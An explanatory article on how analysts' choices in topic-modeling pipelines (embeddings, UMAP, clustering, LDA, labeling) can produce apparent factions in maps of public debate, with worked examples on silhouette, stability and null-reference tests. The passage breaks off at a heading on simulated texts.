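# How analysts' choices in topic modeling can create apparent factions

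## How a discourse map is made and where the analyst chooses

A discourse map is a picture or table that sorts the texts or participants of a public debate into named groups. Researchers, companies and government departments make these maps when they have more comments, posts or articles than anyone can read. A program turns each text into a point and groups nearby points, and then a person or a language model names the groups. On a map of the debate about artificial intelligence, one group might be named "licensing costs" and another "innovation defenders". A name like "innovation defenders" suggests a faction, which is a set of people or organisations who share positions on several questions and stand apart from others on them.

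Sometimes such a faction exists. But the grouping also depends on the analyst's decisions, most of them small and nearly all defensible, and another analyst with the same comments could have published a different map. How much of a map comes from the debate and how much from those decisions is an empirical question, and studying it properly requires knowing where the analyst makes them.

### One comment through the pipeline

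Suppose a government consults the public on licences for large AI models and receives 5,000 comments, one of which reads: "Licences for large AI models will cost start-ups more than they cost the giants. I want licences anyway, because nobody outside the labs is checking these systems." The writer worries about the cost to start-ups and the lack of outside oversight, and supports licensing.

The analyst first decides whether to include all 5,000 comments or only those that contain the word "licence". Dropping the rest removes much of the noise but also produces a corpus (the collection under study) in which everybody talks about licensing. *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis* (2026) treats this step as a variable and compares selection methods, from random sampling to a search for texts close in meaning to the analyst's question. Word lists also need judgement.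 *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI in education, kept "perplexity" in its list of model names but dropped "llama", partly because the word so often meant the animal.

The analyst also chooses the unit of analysis. BERTopic, a popular program for this work, is a topic model, which means it groups words or documents by subject. Each group is called a topic. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) lists as one of the program's weaknesses that it assumes one topic per document, when real documents often have several. The comment has to go into one group if the analyst keeps it whole, but splitting it into sentences turns it into two points, and the opening sentence on its own reads like an argument against licences. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026), a review that fitted a topic model to 450 research records, tried both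 whole records and single sentences.

Next, a language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* used a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which gives 384 numbers per text. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), which studied posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used all-mpnet-base-v2. Both are respectable choices. The method assumes, as Grootendorst states, that documents on the same topic are semantically similar. It does not follow that similar documents express the same opinion. A second commenter might write, "Licences for large AI models will cost start-ups more than they cost the giants, so drop the plan." This comment shares most of its words with the first but reaches the opposite conclusion, and a general-purpose embedding will probably put the two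 side by side.

Clustering is difficult in hundreds of dimensions because a point's distances to its nearest and farthest neighbours become similar. Most pipelines therefore first apply UMAP, a method that reduces embeddings to a few dimensions, keeping near neighbours close but distorting larger distances. Roughly, UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then moves the points around in the smaller space, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly drawn others apart. *UMAP* (2018), the paper in which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced the method, lists four settings. The number of neighbours, which the analyst might set to 15 or 50, matters most here. A low number preserves fine detail at the expense of the overall picture, and a high number does the reverse. The analyst also chooses the number of dimensions. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* reduced to five, whereas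 Eklund, Forsman and Drewes, in *An Empirical Configuration Study of a Common Document Clustering Pipeline*, recommend at least 15, based on tests with news articles. The resulting axes have no specific meaning, as the *UMAP* paper warns, so readers should not take left and right on such a picture to mean against and for.

The program then groups the points, usually with k-means or HDBSCAN. With k-means, the analyst sets the number of groups, K. The program places K centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Every comment ends up in exactly one group, even if it fits none of them well. HDBSCAN treats dense regions as clusters and may leave the other points unassigned. Our commenter, who is half in one conversation and half in another, could well be one of those points. In *How Does Science Education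 Research Respond to Sociopolitical Change?* (2026), a BERTopic study of Korean research papers, about a third of the papers fell outside every topic and dropped out of the analysis.

Analysts choose K in various ways. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) used 25 clusters and calls this "a pragmatic choice to allow graphs". *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* tried values from 10 to 200 and chose 150 using the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops improving the fit by much. HDBSCAN needs no K, and analysts often prefer it for that reason. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) chose it partly so that the algorithm could "discover the natural topic structure in the data", but then merged the resulting topics until 25 remained. Even without merging, HDBSCAN requires a minimum cluster size, which, like K, strongly influences how many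 clusters appear. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* set this minimum at 541, so no theme with fewer than 541 texts could form a cluster.

The clusters still have no content that a reader can see. BERTopic supplies keywords by scoring each word t in each cluster c:

score = (count of t in c) × log(1 + A / count of t in all clusters),

where A is the average number of words per cluster. Say A is 10,000. If "start-ups" occurs 400 times in our comment's cluster and 500 times overall, it scores about 1,220. "AI" occurs 600 times in the cluster but 6,000 times overall, and scores about 590. So "start-ups" goes to the top of the list although "AI" is the more frequent word. The analyst can score all words, or filter them first. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* kept only nouns, adjectives and proper nouns, which makes for tidy lists. It also throws out verbs such as "oppose" and the word "not",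 and with them much of the language in which people take sides.

The last step is to label each topic. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), four of the co-authors read documents and keywords and named the topics by hand. Many analysts now give this job to a language model. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a marketing study, gave GPT-4o-mini the three most representative texts of each topic and requested a concise label. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025) gave a smaller model 10 to 15 keywords and short excerpts. Somebody still decides what goes into the prompt and what to ask for, so both papers' presentation of this as a move towards objectivity seems only half right. A request for a theme might yield "Licensing costs for start-ups". A request for a name for the commenters might yield "Start-up defenders",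 and the map would then put our writer, who wants licences, in the same camp as the person who wants the plan dropped.

### The older route: LDA

Before embeddings became popular, the standard topic model was Latent Dirichlet Allocation, or LDA, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, describe it through an imaginary writing process. The process draws a document's topic proportions at random, for example 60 per cent licensing costs and 40 per cent oversight. For each word, it draws a topic from those proportions, then a word from that topic. The fitting program starts with the words and looks for the topics and proportions most likely to have generated them.

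LDA is useful for our comment because it can record both subjects the writer raised. The analyst loses that mixture by assigning each comment to its largest topic to draw a map with clean groups. Keeping the proportions is equally defensible but makes the map much harder to draw.

LDA ignores word order, which Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, defends as reasonable for finding coarse subject matter. It is poorly suited to finding sides, because "Ban open models, not closed ones" and "Ban closed models, not open ones" contain the same words, so LDA treats them as the same document. The analyst also chooses the number of topics in advance. Blei's examples use 100 topics for 17,000 articles from *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*. The settings alpha and beta, which *Computationally Intensive Research* (2025) lists alongside the number of topics, control how many topics a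 document tends to mix and how many words a topic tends to spread over, respectively.

Blei and his co-authors say in a footnote that they call the model's variables "topics" for the word's intuitive appeal, and that they make "no epistemological claims" about these variables beyond their usefulness for representing probability distributions over words. A reader who sees factions in the output is claiming much more than they did.

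### Counting the specifications

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, from cleaning the text to naming the groups. For the consultation, a modest study might face these:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | every comment | comments that mention licences |
| Unit | whole comment | single sentence |
| Embedding model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
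| UMAP neighbours | 15 | 50 |
| UMAP dimensions | 5 | 15 |
| Clustering method | k-means | HDBSCAN |
| Grain | few large groups | many small groups |
| Keywords | all words | nouns and adjectives |
| Label prompt | name the theme | name the commenters |

Nine choices with two options each give 2⁹, or 512, specifications. The choices in the first seven rows determine which comments are grouped together, which makes 128 possible groupings, and those in the last two rows give four ways of describing each grouping. Running each specification with ten random seeds would take 5,120 runs. The table does not include LDA.

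In a real experiment, Eklund and colleagues tested 1,792 configurations by combining two embedding methods, eight numbers of dimensions, seven ways of reducing to those dimensions and sixteen clustering settings, while holding the choice of texts fixed within each dataset. Many of the 512 maps may be nearly identical, in which case the choices hardly matter. But a published map is usually only one of them, and its readers cannot tell what the other 511 look like. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all reasonable specifications and report the whole spread of results.

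### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists met this problem earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices open to an analyst, any of which may change the result. To show what such choices can do, the researchers ran an experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. After the researchers adjusted statistically for the age of each student's father, the students who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates, a statistically significant difference.

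They also simulated the problem using random data with no real effect. A test at the usual threshold should find an effect in such data 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who can choose between two related outcome measures, or combine them, finds one 9.5 per cent of the time. If the researcher can also collect a few more observations, control for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reaches 61 per cent.

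None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the best decision and the wish for a result. They looked at how some 30 articles handled reaction times that were "too fast" to count, and found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others. Because none of these cut-offs was wrong, a researcher who has seen which one gives the wanted result can defend choosing it.

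Gelman and Loken (2013) also argued, in *The garden of forking paths*, that the problem can arise even if the researcher runs only one analysis. If the analyst fixes the choices φ before seeing the data y, the result is T(y; φ). Trying many versions and reporting the best is fishing, which most researchers rightly deny doing. In an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), the researcher makes one reasonable set of choices after looking at the data, but would have made different, equally reasonable choices had the data looked different. To the researcher, this feels like doing one analysis. Gelman and Loken came to regret the word "fishing", partly because researchers who know they never fished conclude that the criticism does not apply to them.

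The mechanism carries over fairly well to discourse maps, but the 61 per cent figure does not, because it is a rate of false positives in significance tests and a map usually comes with no test. An analyst might run the pipeline with K at 5, find the groups muddled, try 8, see a clear "safety" group and a clear "industry" group, and stop there. Each step is sensible, but an analyst who expects two camps will find a map with two camps easier to interpret. Interpretability is a common criterion for choosing a model. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* used it, alongside statistical diagnostics, to choose the number of topics, and the Korean study included "face validity" among five criteria for picking from 90 candidate models.

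Topic modelling is exploratory, so it is reasonable for analysts to try several settings when looking for passages worth reading. *Computationally Intensive Research* recommends going back and forth between preparing the text and modelling it until the topics improve. This becomes a problem when the map they kept goes into a policy document as a finding about who is on which side, because readers may not see the choices behind it. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which used AI agents to reanalyse published empirical papers, found that the papers often gave little or no discussion to the choices that most affected their conclusions, apparently because those choices looked routine. Those papers did not use topic models, but a minimum cluster size also looks like a routine choice.

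### Topic, position and faction

A topic is what people talk about, while a position is an answer to a question, such as whether the government should license large models. Our two commenters share a topic, the cost of licences to start-ups, but hold opposite positions on it. A program that groups texts by subject is working correctly when it puts their comments together.

Analysts can measure stance separately from the reasons behind it. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of what Reddit users think of data centres, used a language model to explain the stance in each post, then clustered those explanations with BERTopic. Each cluster represents a reason, while the stance is identified separately. Because the clustering uses a model's paraphrase of the posts, the resulting map also depends on the wording of the model's prompt.

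Even a reliable measure of people's positions on one question does not show that they form a faction. People who support licences share a position, but so do people who like coffee. Three things are needed to show that a map contains factions, and a topic map alone does not provide any of them.

Members of a faction have to share positions on several questions. If people who want licences also tend to want strict liability for developers and limits on the release of model weights (the files that let anyone run a model), then knowing a person's position on one question helps predict their positions on the others, and it begins to make sense to call these people a faction.

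Real factions also have a gap between them, with few people in the middle. Suppose 800 commenters answer those three questions by tossing a coin for each one. About 100 will say yes to everything, about 100 will say no to everything, and about 600 will give mixed answers. An analyst could still quote the two extremes and make them sound like camps.

The groups also have to persist under other reasonable analyses, though not necessarily all of them. A small but real faction may disappear when the analyst asks for only four groups, and its absence from that map is not evidence against it. What counts as persisting depends on which kind of choice the analyst has changed.

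### Three kinds of choice

Some choices should not affect the findings, most plainly the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random steps. UMAP's layout varies from run to run, and Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, draws on 1,140 runs of BERTopic to warn that the same settings may give different results the next time. Compton treats k-means as repeatable once K is set, but Eklund and colleagues correctly count it among the random components, since ordinary versions start from randomly placed centres. Fixing the seed, as *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* did at 42, lets other people repeat the run exactly, but it doesn't show whether another seed would give the same result. Analysts should not report a faction that disappears when they change the seed.

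K, HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size and, to a large extent, UMAP's number of neighbours control the map's resolution. Changing the resolution should change the map in an orderly way, with small groups nesting inside large ones. A map of twenty groups and a map of five can both be right, just as a list of towns and a list of counties can. If moving from five groups to six splits one group and leaves the others alone, the boundaries look reliable. If it reshuffles members across all the groups, the boundaries probably reflect the setting more than real divisions among the commenters.

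An analyst who changes the corpus, the embedding or the prompt also changes the question. A map of comments that mention licences describes a different population from a map of all comments. A different embedding applies a different notion of similarity, and a prompt that requests each writer's stance produces different material from one that requests a summary. Two such maps can therefore disagree and both be accurate, but this can become too easy an excuse. An analyst who picked an embedding model for its speed did not intend to ask a different question, and an official who reads that "the public falls into two camps" will not take the claim to apply only to one model, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A claim about the public has to hold under every version of the question that its wording covers.

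Some choices have more than one effect. For example, replacing k-means with HDBSCAN changes both the resolution and what it means to belong to a group, because k-means assigns everyone to a group while HDBSCAN can leave some people ungrouped.

### Measuring whether two maps agree

Analysts usually measure how much a grouping has changed with the adjusted Rand index, which compares pairs of items to calculate the agreement between two groupings of the same items. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0. For example, if one analysis groups six documents as 123 and 456, and another groups them as 12 and 3456, only document 3 has moved.

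Six documents make 15 pairs. Both groupings put the same four pairs together (1 with 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6) and keep the same six apart (1 and 2 each paired with 4, 5 and 6). So they agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67 per cent.

But groupings with these sizes would agree on many pairs by luck. The 123/456 grouping puts 6 pairs together and 9 apart; the 12/3456 grouping puts 7 together and 8 apart. By chance one would expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs to be together in both and 9 × 8 / 15 = 4.8 to be apart in both, which makes 7.6 agreements. The index is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

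adjusted Rand index = (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) = 2.4 / 7.4 ≈ 0.32.

Moving one of the six documents has lowered the index from 1 to 0.32. In a corpus of 5,000, a single move would barely change it, so what a given value means depends on the size and number of the groups. When the two groupings come from repeated or slightly altered analyses, the index measures stability, or how much the result stays the same. When one grouping consists of groups already known to be in the data, it measures recovery, or how closely the result matches those groups. Eklund and colleagues used it to measure recovery on news articles already labeled by section, such as sport or film.

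An average over all pairs is a poor test of a claim about one faction, because a small group can dissolve while the rest of the map stays the same. Jaccard overlap can be calculated for one group at a time. It is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of different items in the two sets combined. Groups 456 and 3456 share three documents out of four, so their overlap is 0.75. Groups 123 and 12 share two out of three, or 0.67. The measure also works for keywords. Two lists of ten words with five in common contain 15 different words, so their overlap is 0.33.

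HDBSCAN complicates both measures because two runs may leave different comments unassigned. The analyst can treat the unassigned comments as one more group, drop them from the comparison, or put each in its most likely cluster, as Eklund and colleagues did. Dropping them will often make two maps look more alike than they are, since these comments tend to lie near the boundaries between clusters.

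## Why clustering finds groups in data that have none

A clustering program divides the points it receives into groups whether or not there are gaps between them. Even when the data have no real groups, two analyses can produce identical groupings, and the scores that analysts check afterwards can look good.

With k-means this follows from what the program minimises. It looks for K centres, c₁ to c_K, that make the following quantity as small as possible:

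Q = (1/n) × Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

Here n is the number of commenters, xᵢ is the position of commenter i, and the minimum selects the nearest centre. Q is therefore the average squared distance between a commenter and the nearest centre, and it has no term for gaps between groups. Adding a centre never moves a commenter further from the nearest one, so the smallest possible Q never rises as K increases, and it reaches zero once there is a centre at every commenter's position. An analyst who sets K to five will get five groups as long as the commenters hold at least five different positions.

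### Opinions spread evenly along a line

Suppose the 5,000 commenters on AI licences each take a position between 0 (no licences) and 1 (a licence for every model), with as many people at 0.5 as anywhere else. Their positions have no gap between them, so the commenters don't form factions.

Points spread evenly over a stretch of width w have a variance of w²/12. The whole line therefore has a variance of 1/12. If k-means cuts it into K equal parts, the variance left inside each part is (1/K)²/12, so the share removed is

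1 − 1/K².

Splitting opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 into two equal groups removes 75 per cent of the variance, and splitting them into three removes 89 per cent. In a policy report, the first figure could easily become "two camps explain 75 per cent of the variation in opinion", which would be arithmetically correct. But the split puts people at 0.49 and 0.51, who almost agree, in opposite camps, and groups people at 0.49 with people at 0.01.

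A significance test cannot show whether the groups are real. The two camps have average positions of 0.25 and 0.75, and an ordinary t-test on 5,000 people gives a t-value of about 122, where 2 is usually enough. But the t-test assumes that the groups were defined before anyone looked at the positions, and k-means chose the groups to make their positions differ. The same problem arises when opinions are not evenly spread. If they follow a bell curve, with most people in the middle, a split at the average still removes 64 per cent of the variance (exactly 2/π).

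The effect weakens as the number of dimensions grows. If opinions evenly fill a cube with d unrelated dimensions, splitting it in half reduces the variance within groups by 75/d per cent, which is 37.5 per cent in two dimensions and only 0.2 per cent in 384. Accidental splits of raw embeddings will therefore rarely look convincing unless a few directions dominate. But only a few dimensions remain after UMAP, and opinion on a single policy may well be close to one-dimensional.

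### Why the silhouette score looks good

Many analysts check their clusters with the silhouette. For each person, a is the average distance to the others in the same group, and b is the average distance to the people in the nearest other group. The person's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette of the whole grouping is the average of everyone's scores.

Take somebody at x in the lower half of the line. A share 2x of that half lies to the left, at an average distance of x/2, and the rest lies to the right, at an average distance of (0.5 − x)/2. This gives

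a = x² + (0.5 − x)².

The upper half has its average at 0.75, so b = 0.75 − x. Up to the boundary b is larger than a, which makes the score

1 − a/b = (0.5 − 2x²) / (0.75 − x).

Averaging this from 0 to 0.5 gives 2 − (5/4) ln 3, or about 0.63, and the upper half is a mirror image.

Kaufman and Rousseeuw proposed a scale for such values in 1990. As the tutorial site Baeldung reports it, a silhouette above 0.70 indicates strong structure and one from 0.51 to 0.70 reasonable structure. Hyperskill, another tutorial site, adds that structure scoring 0.26 to 0.50 "might be artificial". By this scale the two invented camps are reasonable, and the same calculation for larger K gives much the same verdict:

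| Groups | Variance removed | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.56 |

The average silhouette stays above 0.51 however large K becomes, and it is highest at K = 2. *Silhouette Clustering*, from The Computational Democracy Project (which maintains Polis, a tool for public consultations), notes that analysts frequently use the silhouette to choose K. An analyst who chose the K with the highest average would always divide this line into two camps.

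The score is high because it compares average distances. Someone at 0.2 is much closer on average to the lower half than to the upper half and scores 0.76, although there is no gap between the halves. Only the scores near the boundary reveal this, since a person at 0.45 scores 0.32 and a person at 0.5 scores zero. A plot of the individual scores would show this gradual decline, which the average score hides.

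### Why the split is stable

Another common check is to repeat the analysis on different samples and see whether the same groups appear. Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham use this check in *How Many Topics?* (2014) to choose the number of topics, K. They fit a model to random subsets of the documents and favour the K whose lists of top words change least. They reason that the results vary when K is wrong because the program has to arbitrarily split a real topic if K is too high, or merge some if it is too low.

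Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed that this intuition can fail badly when samples are large. They measure the distance between two groupings as the share of pairs of points that one grouping puts together and the other separates. They call an algorithm stable if the average distance between its groupings of two independent samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow. They proved that this happens whenever the quantity the algorithm minimises has a single best solution, whether or not K is the right number of groups. A large sample resembles its population, so the best grouping of the sample is close to a best grouping of the population. If the population has only one best grouping, the groupings of any two large samples are close to it and therefore to each other.

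The evenly spread line is one of their examples. If the groups have widths w₁ to w_K, then Q is the sum of the wᵢ³/12, which is smallest when all widths are equal. Each K therefore has one best solution, so k-means is stable on this line whether K is two, three or twenty. With 5,000 commenters and two groups, the boundary will usually fall within 0.01 of the midpoint, and two samples of that size will put only about one person in 200 in different groups.

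Data with real groups can fail the same check. Ben-David and colleagues spread half the points evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16, then asked a clustering program for three groups. It must split one of the two real groups, and splitting either is equally good, so the answer changes from sample to sample. If the right-hand group holds slightly more than half of the points, the data are no longer symmetric. Splitting that group becomes the better solution, and the three groups become stable even though three is still the wrong number.

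In *Clustering stability*, an overview of this research, von Luxburg (2010) calls the theorem's interpretation "distressing" but argues that it is partly an artefact of assuming a program that always finds the best solution. Real k-means starts from random centres and can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. If the data contain well-separated clusters and K is too large, different starts put the spare centre in different clusters, where it tends to stay. It has been proved that, for two well-separated bell curves and three centres, with a suitable way of picking the starting centres, the program splits the first curve in about half of runs and the second in the rest. Because its results vary in this way, real k-means can show that K is too large.

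Stability checks are reasonable, but they cannot reveal that points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 have no groups. Suppose the boundary between two groups starts at t. The centres move to t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the new boundary lies halfway between them, at t/2 + 1/4. A boundary that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.3, then 0.4, then 0.45, approaching 0.5. Every start leads to the same split, so changing the random seed will not show that the groups are artificial.

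Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved an upper limit on instability that depends on how many points lie in a narrow band around the cluster boundaries. A very unstable result therefore suggests that a boundary runs through a region dense with points. They also gave counterexamples to the reverse, so a stable result does not show that the boundary runs through empty space.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

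In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) proved that no rule for grouping two or more points by the distances between them can meet all three of a set of conditions that each sound reasonable. This is an obstacle to finding a clustering rule that needs no K and can simply be trusted.

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
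- Richness: for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups does not change the grouping.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency conflict. Richness means that some set of distances, A, makes the rule put every point in its own group, and another set, B, makes it put all the points in one group. Multiplying B by a large enough number makes every distance exceed the corresponding distance in A. Scale invariance requires the rule to still return one group. The enlarged B is also A with every between-group distance stretched, because all distances in A are between groups. Consistency therefore requires the rule to put every point in its own group, but scale invariance requires a single group.

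Every clustering method lacks some desirable property. With a fixed K, k-means cannot return every possible grouping, so it lacks richness. A rule that links any two comments closer than, for example, 0.3 and treats each linked chain as a group lacks scale invariance, because doubling the distances breaks links. The analyst therefore has to supply information that isn't in the distances, such as the number of groups or a threshold.

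The theorem concerns rules that must give an answer for every conceivable set of distances. It does not imply that clusters are never real or that every grouping is as good as any other, and a particular debate may contain two camps so far apart that nearly all methods find them. The consistency condition is also open to question. Suppose a rule puts a set of commenters in one group, and that group consists of two loose circles. If the distances inside each circle shrink far more than those between the circles, the result is two tight clusters. Under consistency, the rule must still keep them together, though a sensible rule probably should separate them. Kleinberg also examined weaker versions of the conditions, which turn the impossibility into a set of trade-offs.

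### Why LDA has many local optima

LDA has a similar problem. Estimating the topics requires knowing which topic each word in each document came from, and estimating that requires knowing the topics. Fitting programs typically start from a random guess and improve the two estimates in turn until neither changes much, so the result depends on the initial guess.

In a small invented corpus, half the words in each comment are either all "open" or all "closed", depending on which models the writer discusses, and the other half are either all "cost" or all "safety". All four combinations are equally common. An analyst who asks for two topics could get an "open" topic and a "closed" topic, each with equal parts "cost" and "safety", or a "cost" topic and a "safety" topic, each with equal parts "open" and "closed". Both solutions fit equally well, because swapping the two pairs of words turns one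 solution into the other and leaves the corpus unchanged. A blend halfway between them fits worse, with the typical probability that the model gives to a word falling from 0.35 to 0.31. A program that accepts only improvements will therefore stay with whichever solution it reaches first.

One analyst might then publish a map that groups people into open-model and closed-model camps, and another a map that groups them into cost and safety camps. Neither map shows real factions, because knowing that a comment contains "open" does not help predict whether it contains "cost" or "safety". Real corpora are less symmetrical, so one solution will usually fit somewhat better, but the program can still stop at a worse one. Experiments, including some with simulated corpora whose topics are known, are needed to determine how often this happens and how much harm it causes.

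### How UMAP can open gaps

UMAP can add gaps of its own before any clustering starts. As the *UMAP* paper describes, the program weights each point's links to its neighbours:

weight = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ).

Here d is the distance to a neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest one, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The program then picks σ separately for each point so that the point's weights add up to log₂ of the number of neighbours, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. A commenter whose neighbours lie at 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 gets the same weights as one whose neighbours lie at 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. This step discards much of the information about how crowded each region is.

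If no two texts are identical, adding the same constant to every distance in the data also raises ρ, the distance from a text to its nearest neighbor, by that constant, so UMAP's weights don't change. Suppose the average distance is 0.5 within groups and 1.0 between them, which gives a silhouette of roughly 0.5. Adding 9 to every distance makes the averages 9.5 and 10.0, and the silhouette falls to about 0.05. With the same starting layout and seed, UMAP draws the same picture for both.

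Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved a result of this kind for t-SNE, an older layout method that also works from neighbours. Adding a constant to all squared distances leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. They showed that a picture with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. They also built an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, which had much weaker clusters but produced an almost indistinguishable picture. High-dimensional data are especially prone to this exaggeration because the distances between points are nearly equal.

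UMAP can also split a continuous spread of opinions by chance. Even when opinions are evenly spread, any finite sample has some sparse stretches. If UMAP links each person to only a few nearest neighbours, there may be no links across a sparse stretch. Nothing then pulls the two sides together, while the random repulsion continues to push them apart. The *UMAP* paper warns that setting the number of neighbours low tends to break the data into many small pieces, and that the method may find structure in noise.

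A more basic cause is that the layout does not change smoothly as the data changes. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping bell curves and ran t-SNE. They then added one more point and slid it from the centre of one curve to the centre of the other. Between 47 and 48 per cent of the way across, its position in the picture jumped from one cluster to the other. There were two good places for the point and none in between, so people with mixed views would appear as firm members of a camp. In another test, t-SNE broke a smooth rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points into two separate pieces. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns with other methods in this family, which includes UMAP.

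umap-learn's documentation page *Using UMAP for Clustering* acknowledges that UMAP can create "false tears in clusters" but still sees valid reasons to cluster its output, with care. umap-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises against k-means for this and suggests HDBSCAN, but also notes that UMAP does not preserve density well, and HDBSCAN relies on density. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, support these methods by showing that t-SNE keeps sufficiently well-separated clusters apart. An actual gap will often survive the layout, but a gap in the picture does not necessarily mean there is a gap in the opinions. How often that inference fails depends on the texts and settings.

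### Testing against data without groups

It is still possible to tell a continuum from real clusters, but the analyst needs to know what the scores look like when there are no groups. Analysts can find this out by running the same procedure on artificial data that have no groups.

The best-known version is the gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, introduced. Let W(K) be the spread that remains within K clusters. Then

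gap(K) = average of log W(K) in the reference data − log W(K) in the real data.

The version of the gap statistic in R Documentation's *clusGap* draws its reference data evenly from a box around the real data. A common rule then picks the smallest K whose gap is no more than one standard error below the gap for K + 1. When the real data are spread evenly along a line, so are the reference data. Splitting either set into two groups removes 75 per cent of its variance, the gap stays near zero for every K, and the rule correctly tends to return one group. If half the commenters were instead between 0 and 0.1 and half between 0.9 and 1, two groups would remove 99.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 75 per cent in the reference data, and the rule would return two groups.

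The gap statistic compares the data with points spread evenly over a box around them. This works when the box has the same shape as the data, but it can fail when a continuum bends. Suppose opinions lie evenly along a half circle, as often happens when dimension reduction turns a line into an arch. Splitting them into two groups removes 68 per cent of the variance, compared with only 60 per cent for points spread evenly over the rectangle around the arch. With enough data, the gap statistic therefore rejects a single group, although the arch has no break.

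The choice of reference data matters even more when people answer several questions. One method that von Luxburg describes scrambles each column of the data separately, which destroys any clusters but also any correlation. Suppose commenters answer five questions, and each person gives the same answer, somewhere between 0 and 1, to all five. The commenters still form an evenly spread line, and splitting them into two groups still removes 75 per cent of the variance. After scrambling, the data fill a five-dimensional cube, and two groups remove only 15 per cent. The unscrambled data therefore appear far more clustered than chance, although the test has detected only that the answers are correlated. Greene and colleagues' reference case, 500 randomly generated documents, has a similar limit. Their stability curve had no strong peak for these documents, which is reassuring about pure noise but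 doesn't show how the method would behave on a continuum of opinion.

Analysts can simulate a single cluster that keeps the data's averages and correlations, usually a bell-shaped one. The simulated points should go through UMAP as well, so that any gaps it creates appear in them too. This test assumes that a single group would be bell-shaped, but a group can also be spread evenly along a line. Splitting such a group in two removes 75 per cent of its variance, compared with 64 per cent for a bell curve, so the test will reject a single cluster if the sample is large enough. That result correctly shows that the data aren't bell-shaped, but analysts can mistake it for evidence of separate camps.

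The dip test avoids that assumption by checking only whether the data have more than one peak. It measures how far the data lie from the nearest distribution with a single peak. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that the test then compares this distance with what evenly spread data produce, because an even spread is the hardest single-peaked case to distinguish from several peaks. Our line is evenly spread, so at the usual threshold the test will wrongly report several peaks only about 5 per cent of the time.

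The dip test needs one number per observation, but an embedding has hundreds. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies the test to the distances between all pairs of points, because separate clusters tend to produce one peak for pairs within a cluster and another for pairs in different clusters. On the evenly spread line, distances become less common as they get longer, so there is only one peak. But a small faction contributes few pairs and may not produce a visible peak. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) also extends the dip test to many dimensions, treating data as one cluster if their distribution has a single peak.

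That view makes the test cautious. *Efficient unimodality test in clustering by signature testing* (2014) measured how often various tests detect two overlapping clusters. With the centres two standard deviations apart, the dip test found them in 3 per cent of runs. Two equal bell curves at that distance merge into a single hump, so the low rate is hardly a fault in the test. At 2.5 standard deviations the rate was 21 per cent, and at three it was 94 per cent. Two real factions whose answers to a question overlap a good deal could therefore look like a continuum. More evidence about that question might not separate them, but their answers to other questions might.

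## Tests on texts whose true groups are known

Running an analysis on data without groups shows whether it invents divisions. To test whether it also detects real ones, researchers need texts whose groups they know in advance. They either generate texts from topics they choose or use a corpus that people have already sorted by hand. They can then measure recovery, which is how well the analysis finds the known groups, as well as stability, which is how consistent its results are across runs. High stability doesn't guarantee good recovery, because ten runs could all wrongly merge the same two topics.

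### Simulated texts

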